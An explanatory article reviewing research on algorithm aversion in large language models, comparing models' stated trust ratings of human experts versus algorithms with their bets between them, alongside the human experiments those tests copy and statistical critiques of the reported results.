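# Stated and revealed algorithm aversion in large language models

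## Algorithm aversion and the difference between saying and choosing

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust or choose an algorithm less than a human who performs equally well or worse. Psychologists found it in people, and researchers now look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. In mid-2024, researchers asked eight language models how much they would trust a cardiologist and an algorithm to diagnose a disease, and most of the models rated the cardiologist higher. The researchers also showed the models ten past predictions from each and told them to bet 100 dollars on one of the two. The models bet on the algorithm 52.8% of the time and on the cardiologist 34.6% of the time, although each had the better record in half of the trials.

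Bo, Mok and Anderson reported this result in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (February 2026). They had also rerun both tests on newer models that January and found the gap slightly reversed, with the ratings leaning towards the algorithm more than the bets did.

Both tests copy experiments on people. The 2024 models responded much like the human participants in the rating test, but did nearly the opposite in the betting test.

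### The experiment behind the bet

Simple statistical formulas have a long record of beating human forecasters. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies, which reached that conclusion, and a later meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed humans by 10% on average. People often chose the human forecaster anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and they tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants.

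In three of the studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read details about a past applicant, such as test scores, interview and essay quality, and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, the respect of classmates and early career success. A statistical model built from the same kind of data made its own predictions. In the other two studies, participants estimated where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers, given facts such as its population rank and number of major airports.

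Four of the five studies randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions, which differed only in what participants saw before the choice that counted. The table gives the conditions for the first student study and the average confidence participants later expressed on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Condition | What participants saw first | Confidence in the statistical model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
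|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Human | Their own 15 forecasts and the true results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Statistical model | The model's 15 forecasts and the true results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | Both sets of forecasts and the true results | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants then had ten more students to forecast, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose once, for all ten rounds, whether their own forecasts or the statistical model's would determine their bonus. The airport studies paid for a single forecast, with a dollar for the exact rank and 15 cents less for every place it was off.

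People who had watched the statistical model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This drop appeared in both tasks and in all four studies that varied what people saw. Human forecasters made 15 to 29% more error than the model in the student task and 90 to 97% more in the airport task, so poor performance by the model cannot explain the drop. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both records, and the model did better for 83% of them, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Watching the human err did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

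The effect has limits. In the first airport study, the drop was no longer statistically significant when Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the participants in the "both" group who had seen the statistical model win. In the larger repeat, with 1,036 people, the drop was significant in that group. Among participants in the repeat who thought the model was more likely than they were to predict a rank exactly, 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

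Most of these participants were choosing between an algorithm and themselves, so pride and overconfidence could influence their choices. The last study removed that influence by offering another participant's forecasts instead of their own, and the drop remained. This study is the closest human counterpart to the bet that Bo and colleagues gave to language models, in which the model chooses between two other predictors and always sees both track records.

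Participants who had seen the statistical model perform reported about equal confidence in it and in the human, yet most of them had bet on the human. Their bets favoured the human more than their ratings did. This is the reverse of the gap in the 2024 language models, whose bets favoured the human less than their ratings did. Participants gave their ratings after choosing, but the timing probably does not explain the gap between their ratings and bets, because adjusting the ratings to justify the choice would have narrowed it.

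### The survey behind the trust question

The rating test comes from a survey that Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) ran for *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* and drew on in *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of their experiments for marketers. People rated how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm to do each of 26 tasks, including piloting a plane, predicting the weather, hiring and firing employees, and recommending music. Bo and colleagues counted 20 tasks (77%) in which people trusted the algorithm less.

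Whether people thought algorithms were better than human experts at a task depended on how objective the task seemed. Castelo and colleagues call a task objective when it involves measurable facts, and subjective when it is open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition. People thought algorithms were better than experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. The proposed explanation is that people believe machines are capable of logic but lack intuition and feeling, and so expect them to do badly at tasks that seem to require intuition.

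The same pattern appeared in behaviour as well as in ratings. In an advertising experiment, 2.1% of viewers clicked on ads for dating advice from a human and 0.5% on ads for dating advice from an algorithm. For financial advice the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which Castelo and colleagues treat as equal.

Perceived objectivity was also easy to shift. In another experiment, participants forecast a stock index. Some read that prices depend on numerical indicators, while others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The second group relied on the algorithm about half as much, but the difference disappeared when participants had first read about algorithms that compose music and recognise emotions. Trust ratings like these therefore depend a good deal on how the question describes the task and the algorithm. This matters when the respondent is a language model, because it has only the description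 to go on.

It is also unclear whether a low rating should count as aversion. The trust question given to language models includes no track record for either the human or the algorithm. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) treat a preference for humans as a "softer" form of aversion when there is no clear evidence about which performs better. Someone who rates a cardiologist above an unnamed algorithm may be making a sensible guess, but betting against a predictor after seeing that it has the better record is much harder to defend.

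### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found people leaning towards the machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave that name to the opposite tendency, trusting or choosing an algorithm more than a human whose performance is equal or better. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

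Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a person weighs 143 pounds, hears advice of 163, and settles on 153. The weight on advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it fully gives 1.

In their first experiment, 202 people did this task, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to earlier participants. Logg and colleagues found the same preference in forecasts of which songs would climb the charts and of how attractive one person would find another. The attraction result is hard to reconcile with the one from the dating advertisements.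 Fellow researchers whom they asked to predict it had expected aversion.

The preference for the algorithm's estimate weakened when people had to choose between it and their own, and when the participants were professional forecasters. The professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Much of the apparent conflict with the 2015 experiment disappears when we consider its control groups. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen no forecasts chose the statistical model more often than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, but later writers often cite them for the much broader claim that people distrust algorithms in general. It also matters whom the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues' first experiment compared it with a crowd of ordinary participants,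 while the survey behind the trust question compared it with a trained expert, so different results would be unsurprising.

Recent work mostly disputes the broad claim that people are averse to algorithms. *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, examines what drives resistance to AI across markets, methods and periods, and so treats aversion as varying with the setting. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, cite it among the studies suggesting that aversion may not be the default. Their own three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, with 841 participants, found little sign of a general aversion. People weighed how much control they would keep against how good the outcome would be, and the weight they gave each differed between financial and romantic decisions.

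Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found none. Participants in that experiment judged whether answers to economics questions were correct, knowing whether human economists or chatbots had supplied them, and they did not systematically favour the humans. The more useful part for present purposes is the theory, which separates two things that the word "aversion" runs together. An evaluator cannot observe the quality *q* of an answer directly, but has a noisy signal *s* of it and knows the source *g*, either human (*H*) or algorithm (*A*). The evaluator approves the answer when

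E[*q* | *s*, *g*] ≥ *c*<sub>*g*</sub>

The left side is the quality the evaluator expects given the signal and the source, which depends partly on a prior belief about the source's average ability, written *μ*<sub>*g*</sub>. The right side is how much the evaluator dislikes accepting work from that source, whatever its quality. An evaluator can thus favour humans because of a belief that they are better (*μ*<sub>*H*</sub> > *μ*<sub>*A*</sub>) or because of a distaste for machines (*c*<sub>*A*</sub> > *c*<sub>*H*</sub>). As the signal of quality improves, the prior belief matters less, but the distaste does not change.

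The trust question gives no information about performance, while the bet shows ten results for each predictor. A model can therefore rate a cardiologist higher when it knows nothing about the algorithm, then bet on the algorithm after seeing that it has the better record, without being inconsistent. But this difference in information doesn't explain why several of the 2024 models often bet on the algorithm when it had the *worse* record.

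### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say when asked, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people choose, usually when the choice has consequences. The two often differ. Bo and colleagues mention house buyers who say they want large plots of land and then buy smaller ones, and doctors whose prescriptions do not match the treatments they say they prefer.

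*Measuring Trust* (2000), by Glaeser, Laibson, Scheinkman and Soutter, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in experiments and found that the attitudes people reported did not predict how they acted when they had to trust someone. Schaap and Bosse cite a similar finding from a 2023 study by Himmelstein and Budescu, in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it.

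One common source of disagreement is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do when the consequences are real. In the standard example, survey respondents name a generous price for something they are never asked to pay for. Logg and Schlund suggested in a 2024 working paper that the distinction between hypothetical and real judgments reconciles algorithm aversion with algorithm appreciation. This explanation fits the trust survey, where people only imagined relying on an algorithm, and the weight-guessing experiment, where an accurate answer could win a bonus. It fits the 2015 experiment less well, because people there turned away from the algorithm even with real money at stake.

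Measuring hypothetical bias properly requires asking the same question twice and changing only the stakes. A trust rating and a bet also differ in the task and in the information provided. With language models, the stakes do not even change, because the 100 dollars exist only in the prompt. The rating and the bet are therefore both hypothetical in the economist's sense.

An experiment on charitable donations shows how much people's ratings and behaviour can differ, this time with ratings favouring the AI. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third had no advice. The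 final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

Participants thought much better of the chatbot. They gave it 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 4.35 for the human advisors, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, and the gaps for rationality and quality of advice were about as large. Their donations tell another story:

| Advisor | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
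|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A further analysis found weak to moderate evidence of no difference, so a small effect remains possible.

These results don't establish that people ignored an advisor they trusted. When advisors named a sum, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.7 and the humans' £35.9, so participants who followed either one would have settled on similar amounts on average. The chatbot also affirmed what the participant was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors, and people can rate such advice highly without changing their minds. A high rating for an advisor is therefore weak evidence about what people will do after the conversation. Maier and colleagues also never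 had participants choose between the two advisors, so the experiment doesn't show which one they would have picked.

### What "preference" means for a language model

We naturally suppose that people's words and choices both reflect an underlying attitude, which a questionnaire or a bet measures more or less well. The tests on language models don't require this assumption. Bo and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not imply that the models hold preferences, and that they measured preferences embedded in the text the models generate.

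The donation experiment shows why this caution is needed. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the chatbot, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, both when the prompt cast it as a participant and when it cast it as an advisor. In conversations with people, it suggested giving a little over a third. Asking which figure is the chatbot's real preference is not very useful. Maier and colleagues conclude that a model's output does not directly reveal stable dispositions inside it, and that the model and its user shape the output together.

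In this research, a model's preference is a pattern in its answers when the same kind of prompt is repeated many times. Saying that a 2024 model stated a preference for the cardiologist means that it gave the cardiologist a higher number on average over 100 repetitions, with the order of the two agents shuffled. Saying that it revealed a preference for the algorithm means that it answered "Algorithm" more often than "Cardiologist" over 200 prompts containing track records. Each statement applies only to one version of one model and one way of asking the question.

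## Asking models how much they trust humans and algorithms

In the rating test, the trust gap for each task is the rating a model gives the human minus the rating it gives the algorithm. A positive gap is stated algorithm aversion, and a negative gap is algorithm appreciation. All eight models that Bo and colleagues tested in mid-2024 had a clearly positive gap on average, but none of the six newer models they tested in January 2026 did.

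### From the question to the trust gap

Bo and colleagues used the 26 tasks from the survey by Castelo and colleagues and added one more, estimating air traffic, which they also needed for the betting test. They paired each task with a human expert. The table shows nine of these pairs and the objectivity score that people in the original survey gave each task (higher means more objective). *Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?* (Bo, Mok and colleagues, 2024) lists these scores. It is an early version of the study, and its rating test covered only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

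| Task | Named expert | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting a plane | Pilot | 78 |
| Diagnosing a disease | Cardiologist | 77 |
| Predicting the weather | Meteorologist | 68 |
| Buying stocks | Analyst | 56 |
| Hiring and firing employees | Manager | 49 |
| Predicting recidivism (whether someone will reoffend) | Probation officer | 45 |
| Composing a song | Songwriter | 30 |
| Recommending a romantic partner | Matchmaker | 26 |
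| Recommending music | Radio DJ | 22 |

Some of these experts are better qualified for their task than others. A pilot is licensed to do exactly the task in question, while a radio DJ may not know what a stranger would like to hear. The algorithm is described only as "an algorithm", which could mean a modern autopilot or a program written for a student's homework.

The prompt presents the tasks as a list in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Next to each task is a question about how much the model would trust the named expert and an algorithm, from 1 for no trust to 100 for high trust. The model has to return the list with two numbers for each task. In the sample reply that Bo and colleagues print, the model gives a journalist 75 and an algorithm 70 for writing a news article. For recommending a marketing strategy, it gives a marketer 70 and an algorithm 80. The trust gaps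 are therefore:

news article: 75 − 70 = 5

marketing strategy: 70 − 80 = −10

This reply shows slight aversion on the first task and somewhat stronger appreciation on the second. The mean of the two gaps is −2.5.

Each model rated each task 100 times, giving 2,700 pairs of ratings per model. Bo and colleagues shuffled the order of the tasks and of the two agents because order can affect a model's answers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.3. This is low enough to keep the replies in the right format but still lets them vary a little.

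Unlike the answers of a hundred people, a hundred replies from one model show how consistently that model answers this particular question. With so many repetitions, even a small average gap will be statistically significant.

In the human survey, different people rated the human and the algorithm, so nobody compared the two directly. Bo and colleagues had the models rate both in the same reply to match the betting test, where the model also sees both agents at once.

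### The gaps in the 2024 models

The eight models came in four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. In the names of the Llama models, which are made by Meta, "8b" and "70b" stand for 8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Bo and colleagues give these mean gaps in a chart in the conference version of their paper:

| Family | Smaller model | Mean gap | Larger model | Mean gap |
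|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | gpt-3.5-turbo | 8.61 | gpt-4-turbo | 10.90 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | llama-3-8b | 30.68 | llama-3-70b | 26.74 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | llama-3.1-8b | 27.97 | llama-3.1-70b | 19.95 |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | claude-3-haiku | 17.41 | claude-3-sonnet | 5.14 |

All eight means are significantly above zero. Five of the models had a significant positive gap on all 27 tasks, including those that people consider highly objective.

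The paper contains a discrepancy about the largest gap. The text attributes 30.68 to llama-3-70b, while the chart places it above llama-3-8b. The averages that Bo and colleagues report for smaller and larger models, 21.16 and 15.68, make it possible to check which is right. With the values as the chart has them:

smaller models: (8.61 + 30.68 + 27.97 + 17.41) ÷ 4 = 21.17

larger models: (10.90 + 26.74 + 19.95 + 5.14) ÷ 4 = 15.68

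Swapping the two Llama 3 values would give 20.18 and 16.67, and rounding would explain the remaining difference of 0.01. The chart is therefore almost certainly right, and the sentence in the text is a mistake.

The mistake would reverse the comparison within the Llama 3 family. With the correct values, the larger model has the smaller gap in three of the four families, all but GPT. Bo and colleagues tested the difference by pairing the smaller and larger model of each family on each task, which makes 108 pairs, and found it highly significant, with a moderate effect size (r = −0.42). But those 108 pairs come from only four pairs of models, and the models in a pair can differ in more than size, since gpt-4-turbo belongs to a later generation than gpt-3.5-turbo. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size, because both GPT models had much smaller gaps than any of the four Llama models.

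### How closely the ratings follow people's

If models learn their attitudes to algorithms from human writing, they should distrust algorithms on the same tasks as people do. Bo and colleagues found that they mostly do, with both the models and the people in the original survey trusting the human more than the algorithm on most tasks.

This kind of agreement is easy to achieve, though. People were significantly averse on 20 of the 26 tasks in the survey, so a model that always favoured the human would agree with them on at least 20. Five of the 2024 models did so. In the early version of the study, GPT-3.5's gap pointed the same way as people's on 22 of the 26 tasks and GPT-4's on 21, barely above that minimum.

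A more demanding test is whether a model's gap is larger on the tasks where people's gap is larger. The early version reports a correlation of 0.61 between GPT-3.5's gaps and people's, and 0.75 for GPT-4. (A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) A model that always favoured the human by the same amount wouldn't produce these correlations, so both models reproduced part of the human pattern.

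People rated algorithms higher on tasks they considered more objective, with a correlation of 0.47. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.31. The link between objectivity and the trust gap was weaker, at −0.27 for people, −0.16 for GPT-3.5 and −0.27 for GPT-4, so objectivity explains only a small part of the gap's variation between tasks.

People and the models differed more at the extremes. People's largest gap was for writing a news article, at 42 points. GPT-4's was for hiring and firing employees, at 44.3, and GPT-3.5's was for playing the piano, at 67.8. GPT-4 trusted the algorithm more on four tasks: estimating air traffic, predicting the weather, analysing data and giving directions.

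For the eight models in the full study, Bo and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's gaps:

model's gap = *a* + *b* × people's gap

The slope *b* is how many points the model's gap rises when people's gap rises by one point. The constant *a* is the gap the line predicts for a task on which people trust both agents equally. The slope was positive and statistically significant for every model, and substantially steeper for the larger models.

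Larger models had smaller gaps on average, but their gaps followed people's more closely. Both findings can hold because the mean gap, which is the line's average height, doesn't determine the line's slope. The invented gaps below illustrate this.

| Task | People | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving directions | −10 | 28 | 0 |
| Predicting an election | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Composing a song | 30 | 32 | 30 |
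| **Mean gap** | **10** | **30** | **15** |
| **Slope *b*** | | **0.1** | **0.75** |

The smaller model reports about 30 points less trust in the algorithm than in humans, whatever the task. The larger model reports much less trust in the algorithm for songwriting but no less for directions. This pattern is closer to how people respond, and it also makes the larger model's average gap smaller.

Bo and colleagues describe the steeper slopes as a stronger correlation with human responses, which goes a little too far. A steep slope means that a model's ratings change a lot from task to task in the human direction. It doesn't measure how closely they fit the human pattern. In the table, one model's slope is more than seven times the other's, but both models' gaps correlate perfectly with people's because each model's points lie exactly on a line. The correlations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do measure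 the fit, and they are also higher for the more capable model, but they cover only one pair of models.

### How the wording changes the ratings

The models have only a description to judge from, so Bo and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other descriptions to test how much the words "an algorithm" affect the ratings.

One variation replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent", meaning a language model that carries out tasks. This widened the gap between trust in humans and trust in machines, because the 2024 models trusted a system of their own general kind less than an unspecified algorithm. The lower rating may be a reasonable guess about competence rather than a special dislike. A language model is an odd choice for driving a subway train, and software designed for the purpose would probably be safer.

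The other description gave the algorithm a speciality to match the expert's, such as autonomous driving for the task of driving a car. This narrowed the gap, which suggests that part of the original result came from comparing a qualified human with an unqualified algorithm. But every model rated the human significantly higher under both descriptions.

Bo and colleagues kept the plain word "algorithm" for their main results because the human survey used it and because its results fell between those of the other two wordings. Claude-3-sonnet, which had the smallest gap of the eight models, was no longer available for these tests, so they substituted another model. Any comparison of averages across the three wordings has to leave claude-3-sonnet out.

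The early version of the study suggests that the format of the question can matter even more. The question in its sample prompt is only about "a well qualified human", which implies that the models rated the algorithm in a separate prompt. The average gap for GPT-3.5 was 33.8, about four times the 8.61 for gpt-3.5-turbo when it later rated a named expert and an algorithm together.

The size of this drop is uncertain. The early paper's average for GPT-4, 32.2, is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because GPT-4 favoured the algorithm on four tasks and no task had a gap above 44.3. The reported averages may cover only the tasks on which the models favoured the human. If so, GPT-3.5's average across all tasks would be lower than 33.8, though probably still well above 8.61, since it was averse to the algorithm on 85% of them. We also can't attribute the whole drop to rating the two agents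 side by side, because other things changed between the versions, including the description of the human and possibly the release of gpt-3.5-turbo. Still, the drop is at least as large as most of the differences between models in the 2024 results.

The purpose of the decision can also change the ratings. In *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rate human experts and algorithmic tools for fairness, trust, liking and usefulness across six decision-making tasks. They varied whether the objective was human-centred or machine-centred. GPT-3.5 gave algorithmic tools lower trust ratings when the objective was human-centred than when it was machine-centred.

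Human participants showed a similar pattern in the methods they preferred. They also judged the AI more favourably when its expressed preferences matched their own.

The study appeared in May 2026, but GPT-3.5 was an old model by then, so its result belongs with those of the 2024 models. The study is relevant to the trust question because that question states no objective. "Hiring and firing employees" could mean treating staff fairly or cutting costs by a fixed amount, and a model's rating may depend on which meaning its training makes it more likely to assume. Liu and colleagues found that the same model gave different ratings when they stated the objective. A single trust gap for GPT-3.5 therefore averages over purposes that the prompt leaves open.

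### The newer models in January 2026

Bo and colleagues repeated the rating test in January 2026 with two models from each of the same three companies: gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta. The large gaps found in the earlier test had disappeared. Averaged across tasks, five of the six models showed no significant difference between their trust in humans and in algorithms. The sixth, gpt-5, trusted algorithms slightly more (*p* = 0.04).

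The result for gpt-5 is weak evidence on its own. Even if none of the six models had a real gap, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time.

However, the averages don't show how often a model rated the algorithm above the human. Bo and colleagues also calculated this win rate, which ignores the size of the difference between the two ratings. All six models rated the algorithm higher significantly more often than chance would predict (*p* < 0.001).

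A mean gap near zero can go together with a high win rate when the algorithm wins often by a little and loses rarely by a lot. These ratings are invented:

| Task | Human | Algorithm | Trust gap | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 80 | 88 | −8 | Algorithm |
| Giving directions | 78 | 86 | −8 | Algorithm |
| Predicting the weather | 80 | 86 | −6 | Algorithm |
| Predicting stocks | 60 | 68 | −8 | Algorithm |
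| Composing a song | 90 | 60 | 30 | Human |

The algorithm has the higher rating on four of the five tasks, a win rate of 80%. But its four small leads are cancelled by one large gap in favour of the songwriter, so the mean gap is zero and shows no preference.

Something like this probably happened with the newer models. Bo and colleagues report that the gaps still varied by task, and that the models still preferred human experts for subjective tasks that call for interpretation. Strong preferences for humans on those tasks could offset weaker but more frequent preferences for algorithms elsewhere.

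Both measures have drawbacks. The mean reflects how strongly a model favours one agent, but a few extreme ratings can dominate it. The win rate is closer to what would happen if someone always followed the higher-rated agent, but it treats a one-point lead the same as a fifty-point lead. It also depends on whether neutral responses, in which both agents receive the same rating, are counted. If the algorithm is ahead in 45% of responses, the human is ahead in 25%, and the rest are neutral, the algorithm's win rate is 45% with neutral responses included and 64% without them.

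The very low *p*-values for the win rates also overstate the strength of the evidence. If the test counts each of a model's 2,700 pairs of ratings as a separate comparison, a win rate of about 53% is enough to reach *p* < 0.001. But a model that prefers the algorithm for weather forecasts will usually rate it higher in most of its 100 replies, and those replies all express one opinion. If each task is counted only once, the algorithm would have to come out ahead on 20 of the 27 tasks for the result to be significant even at the 5% level.

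The mean gaps and the win rates may also cover different tasks. Bo and colleagues illustrate the win rates with a chart comparing ratings and bets, and the equivalent 2024 chart used only the six tasks common to both tests. If the 2026 win rates also come from those six, the choice of tasks could partly explain why they disagree with the mean gaps.

As in 2024, smaller models were more averse to algorithms than larger ones across the three families taken together, and the effect was somewhat stronger (r = −0.55, compared with −0.42 in 2024). With average gaps now close to zero, less averse models increasingly favoured the algorithm outright. The only model whose mean significantly favoured the algorithm was gpt-5, the larger of its pair.

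## Asking models to bet on a human or an algorithm

Unlike the rating test, the betting test includes track records. The eight models from mid-2024 bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six of Bo and colleagues' tasks, and several did so even when the human had a far better record. The six newer models tested in January 2026 nearly always bet on the stronger predictor.

### How the test works

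Two of the six tasks, estimating airport traffic (with an air traffic controller as the human) and predicting student performance (admissions officer), come from the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. The other four are diagnosing heart disease (cardiologist), predicting recidivism (probation officer), recommending romantic partners (matchmaker) and rating films (film critic). Bo and colleagues chose these tasks partly because real datasets exist for them, so someone could plausibly have trained an algorithm to do them.

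Each prompt describes the task, lists ten past cases with both agents' predictions and the true outcome, and asks the model to bet on which agent will get one more case right. One agent is designed to be right 90% of the time and the other 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. The prompts never label either agent as stronger or weaker, and the order of the two varies at random. For each task, each of the eight models answered 100 prompts in which the algorithm was the stronger predictor and 100 in which the human was, for 9,600 replies in total.

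Bo and colleagues made the human the better predictor in half of the prompts, so a language model that always backed the stronger predictor would bet on each agent half the time. This balance also let them detect unjustified bets on the algorithm. The human experiment lacked this balance because its statistical model was better than most of the people it competed with.

However, every language model saw both records, so the test can't show whether seeing an algorithm err makes models less willing to bet on it, as it did with people.

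### The heart disease prompt

Bo and colleagues print one prompt in full. It begins by explaining that "we" have built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist to predict cardiovascular disease in patients at a local hospital. Ten cases follow, in which 1 means disease and 0 means no disease:

| Case | Algorithm | Cardiologist | Outcome | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Algorithm |
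| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Algorithm |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Algorithm |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Algorithm |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Cardiologist |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |

The algorithm is right in nine cases and the cardiologist in six. The cardiologist, the weaker predictor here, has a designed accuracy of 50%, so the designed accuracy is evidently a target that individual prompts may not match exactly.

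The model then has to bet 100 dollars on one of the two agents, and loses the 100 dollars if it doesn't bet. The prompt doesn't specify the payout for a winning bet. If the payout is the same for both, the better bet is the agent more likely to be right next time. In the printed reply, the model chooses the algorithm.

The ten cases in this table are too few to show that the algorithm is better. Both agents were right in five of them, so only the other five distinguish between the agents. The algorithm won four of those five, but if the agents were equally good, one or the other would win at least four out of five 37.5% of the time.

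But a bet requires much less than a statistical proof. Suppose that, before seeing the table, we considered every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely for each agent. After seeing nine correct predictions from one and six from the other, we should be about 93% sure that the first is really more accurate. With nine against five, the figure is 97%. (Neither figure is from the paper, and both treat the two records as independent. Using only the five cases on which the agents disagreed gives 89%.)

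Luck could also occasionally make the stronger predictor look worse. If each prediction were drawn separately at 90% or 50% accuracy, the stronger predictor would have the better record in about 97% of prompts, an equal one in 2% and a worse one in 1%. A model that read the records perfectly could therefore still lose a few points, but a larger loss needs another explanation.

### The stake and the obligation to bet

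Economists pay participants so that they will take a decision seriously. Promising a model money in a prompt probably doesn't have this effect. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. The models averaged 68.6% accuracy when promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when told they would not be paid. Four of the models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) were also in the January 2026 rerun of the betting test.

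Money can still affect which option a model chooses. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same factor, which amounts to a change of units, shifted one model's rate of cooperation by up to 64 percentage points. The cooperation rates of the five models tested often moved in opposite directions. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the payment from the prompts barely changed how consistent GPT's choices were, but stakes up to 1,000 times larger made Qwen's choices substantially less consistent.

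Bo and colleagues used only one stake, so we don't know whether a stake of 10 dollars or 10,000 dollars would have changed the bets. But the stake was the same for both agents, so it gave no reason to prefer the algorithm.

Whether a model has to bet may matter more than how much it bets. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) asked three commercial models to label facts about a person, such as their occupation, using only a short text. When the text didn't mention the fact, the correct label was "cannot determine". One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, sometimes gave the occupation of a celebrity with the same name instead. Promising a bonus for every specific label raised the rate of these unsupported answers by 12.4 percentage points.

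This is compatible with the result on effort. A bonus can't make a model better at counting zeros, but it can indicate what kind of answer the person writing the prompt wants. The penalty for not betting probably works in a similar way, turning some "I can't tell" replies into bets. Those bets would reflect the model's default choice more than the evidence it was given.

The penalty had surprisingly little effect on gpt-4-turbo. Neutral responses, which choose neither agent, made up 9.9% of all replies, and 94.0% of them came from this model. It gave neutral responses in about 890 of its 1,200 replies, or 74%. Bo and colleagues left neutral responses out of their analyses of whether models bet correctly, so their results for gpt-4-turbo use only about 300 bets.

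### How often the 2024 models bet on the algorithm

The models bet on the algorithm in 69.9% of prompts about students and 69.6% of those about recidivism. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where 52.8% of replies backed the algorithm, 34.6% backed the human and 12.6% were neutral. Excluding neutral replies, 60% backed the algorithm. At least 140 of gpt-4-turbo's 200 replies on heart disease must have been neutral, because the other seven models together gave fewer than 60 neutral replies across all six tasks. The heart disease figures therefore mostly describe those seven models.

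These totals also imply a minimum rate of mistakes. The algorithm was the stronger predictor in only half of the prompts, so correct bets on it can account for at most 50 of the 69.9 percentage points for students. At least 19.9 points must come from prompts where the admissions officer was stronger, so the models bet on the weaker predictor in at least about 40% of those prompts.

To measure the preference for each model and task, Bo and colleagues use the algorithm-human ratio:

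RR<sub>ah</sub> = P(bets on the stronger predictor when it is the algorithm) ÷ P(bets on the stronger predictor when it is the human)

A ratio above 1 means that a model is better at recognising the stronger predictor when that predictor is the algorithm. A ratio of 1 can mean two very different things, as these invented examples illustrate:

| How the model bets | Correct when algorithm is stronger | Correct when human is stronger | RR<sub>ah</sub> |
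|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the stronger predictor | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Usually on the stronger predictor, but favours the algorithm | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Almost always on the algorithm | 98% | 2% | 49.0 |

The first two patterns both appeared among the 2024 models. Neither gpt-4-turbo nor llama-3.1-8b consistently favoured the algorithm. When gpt-4-turbo placed a bet at all, it usually picked the stronger predictor, while llama-3.1-8b chose more or less at random.

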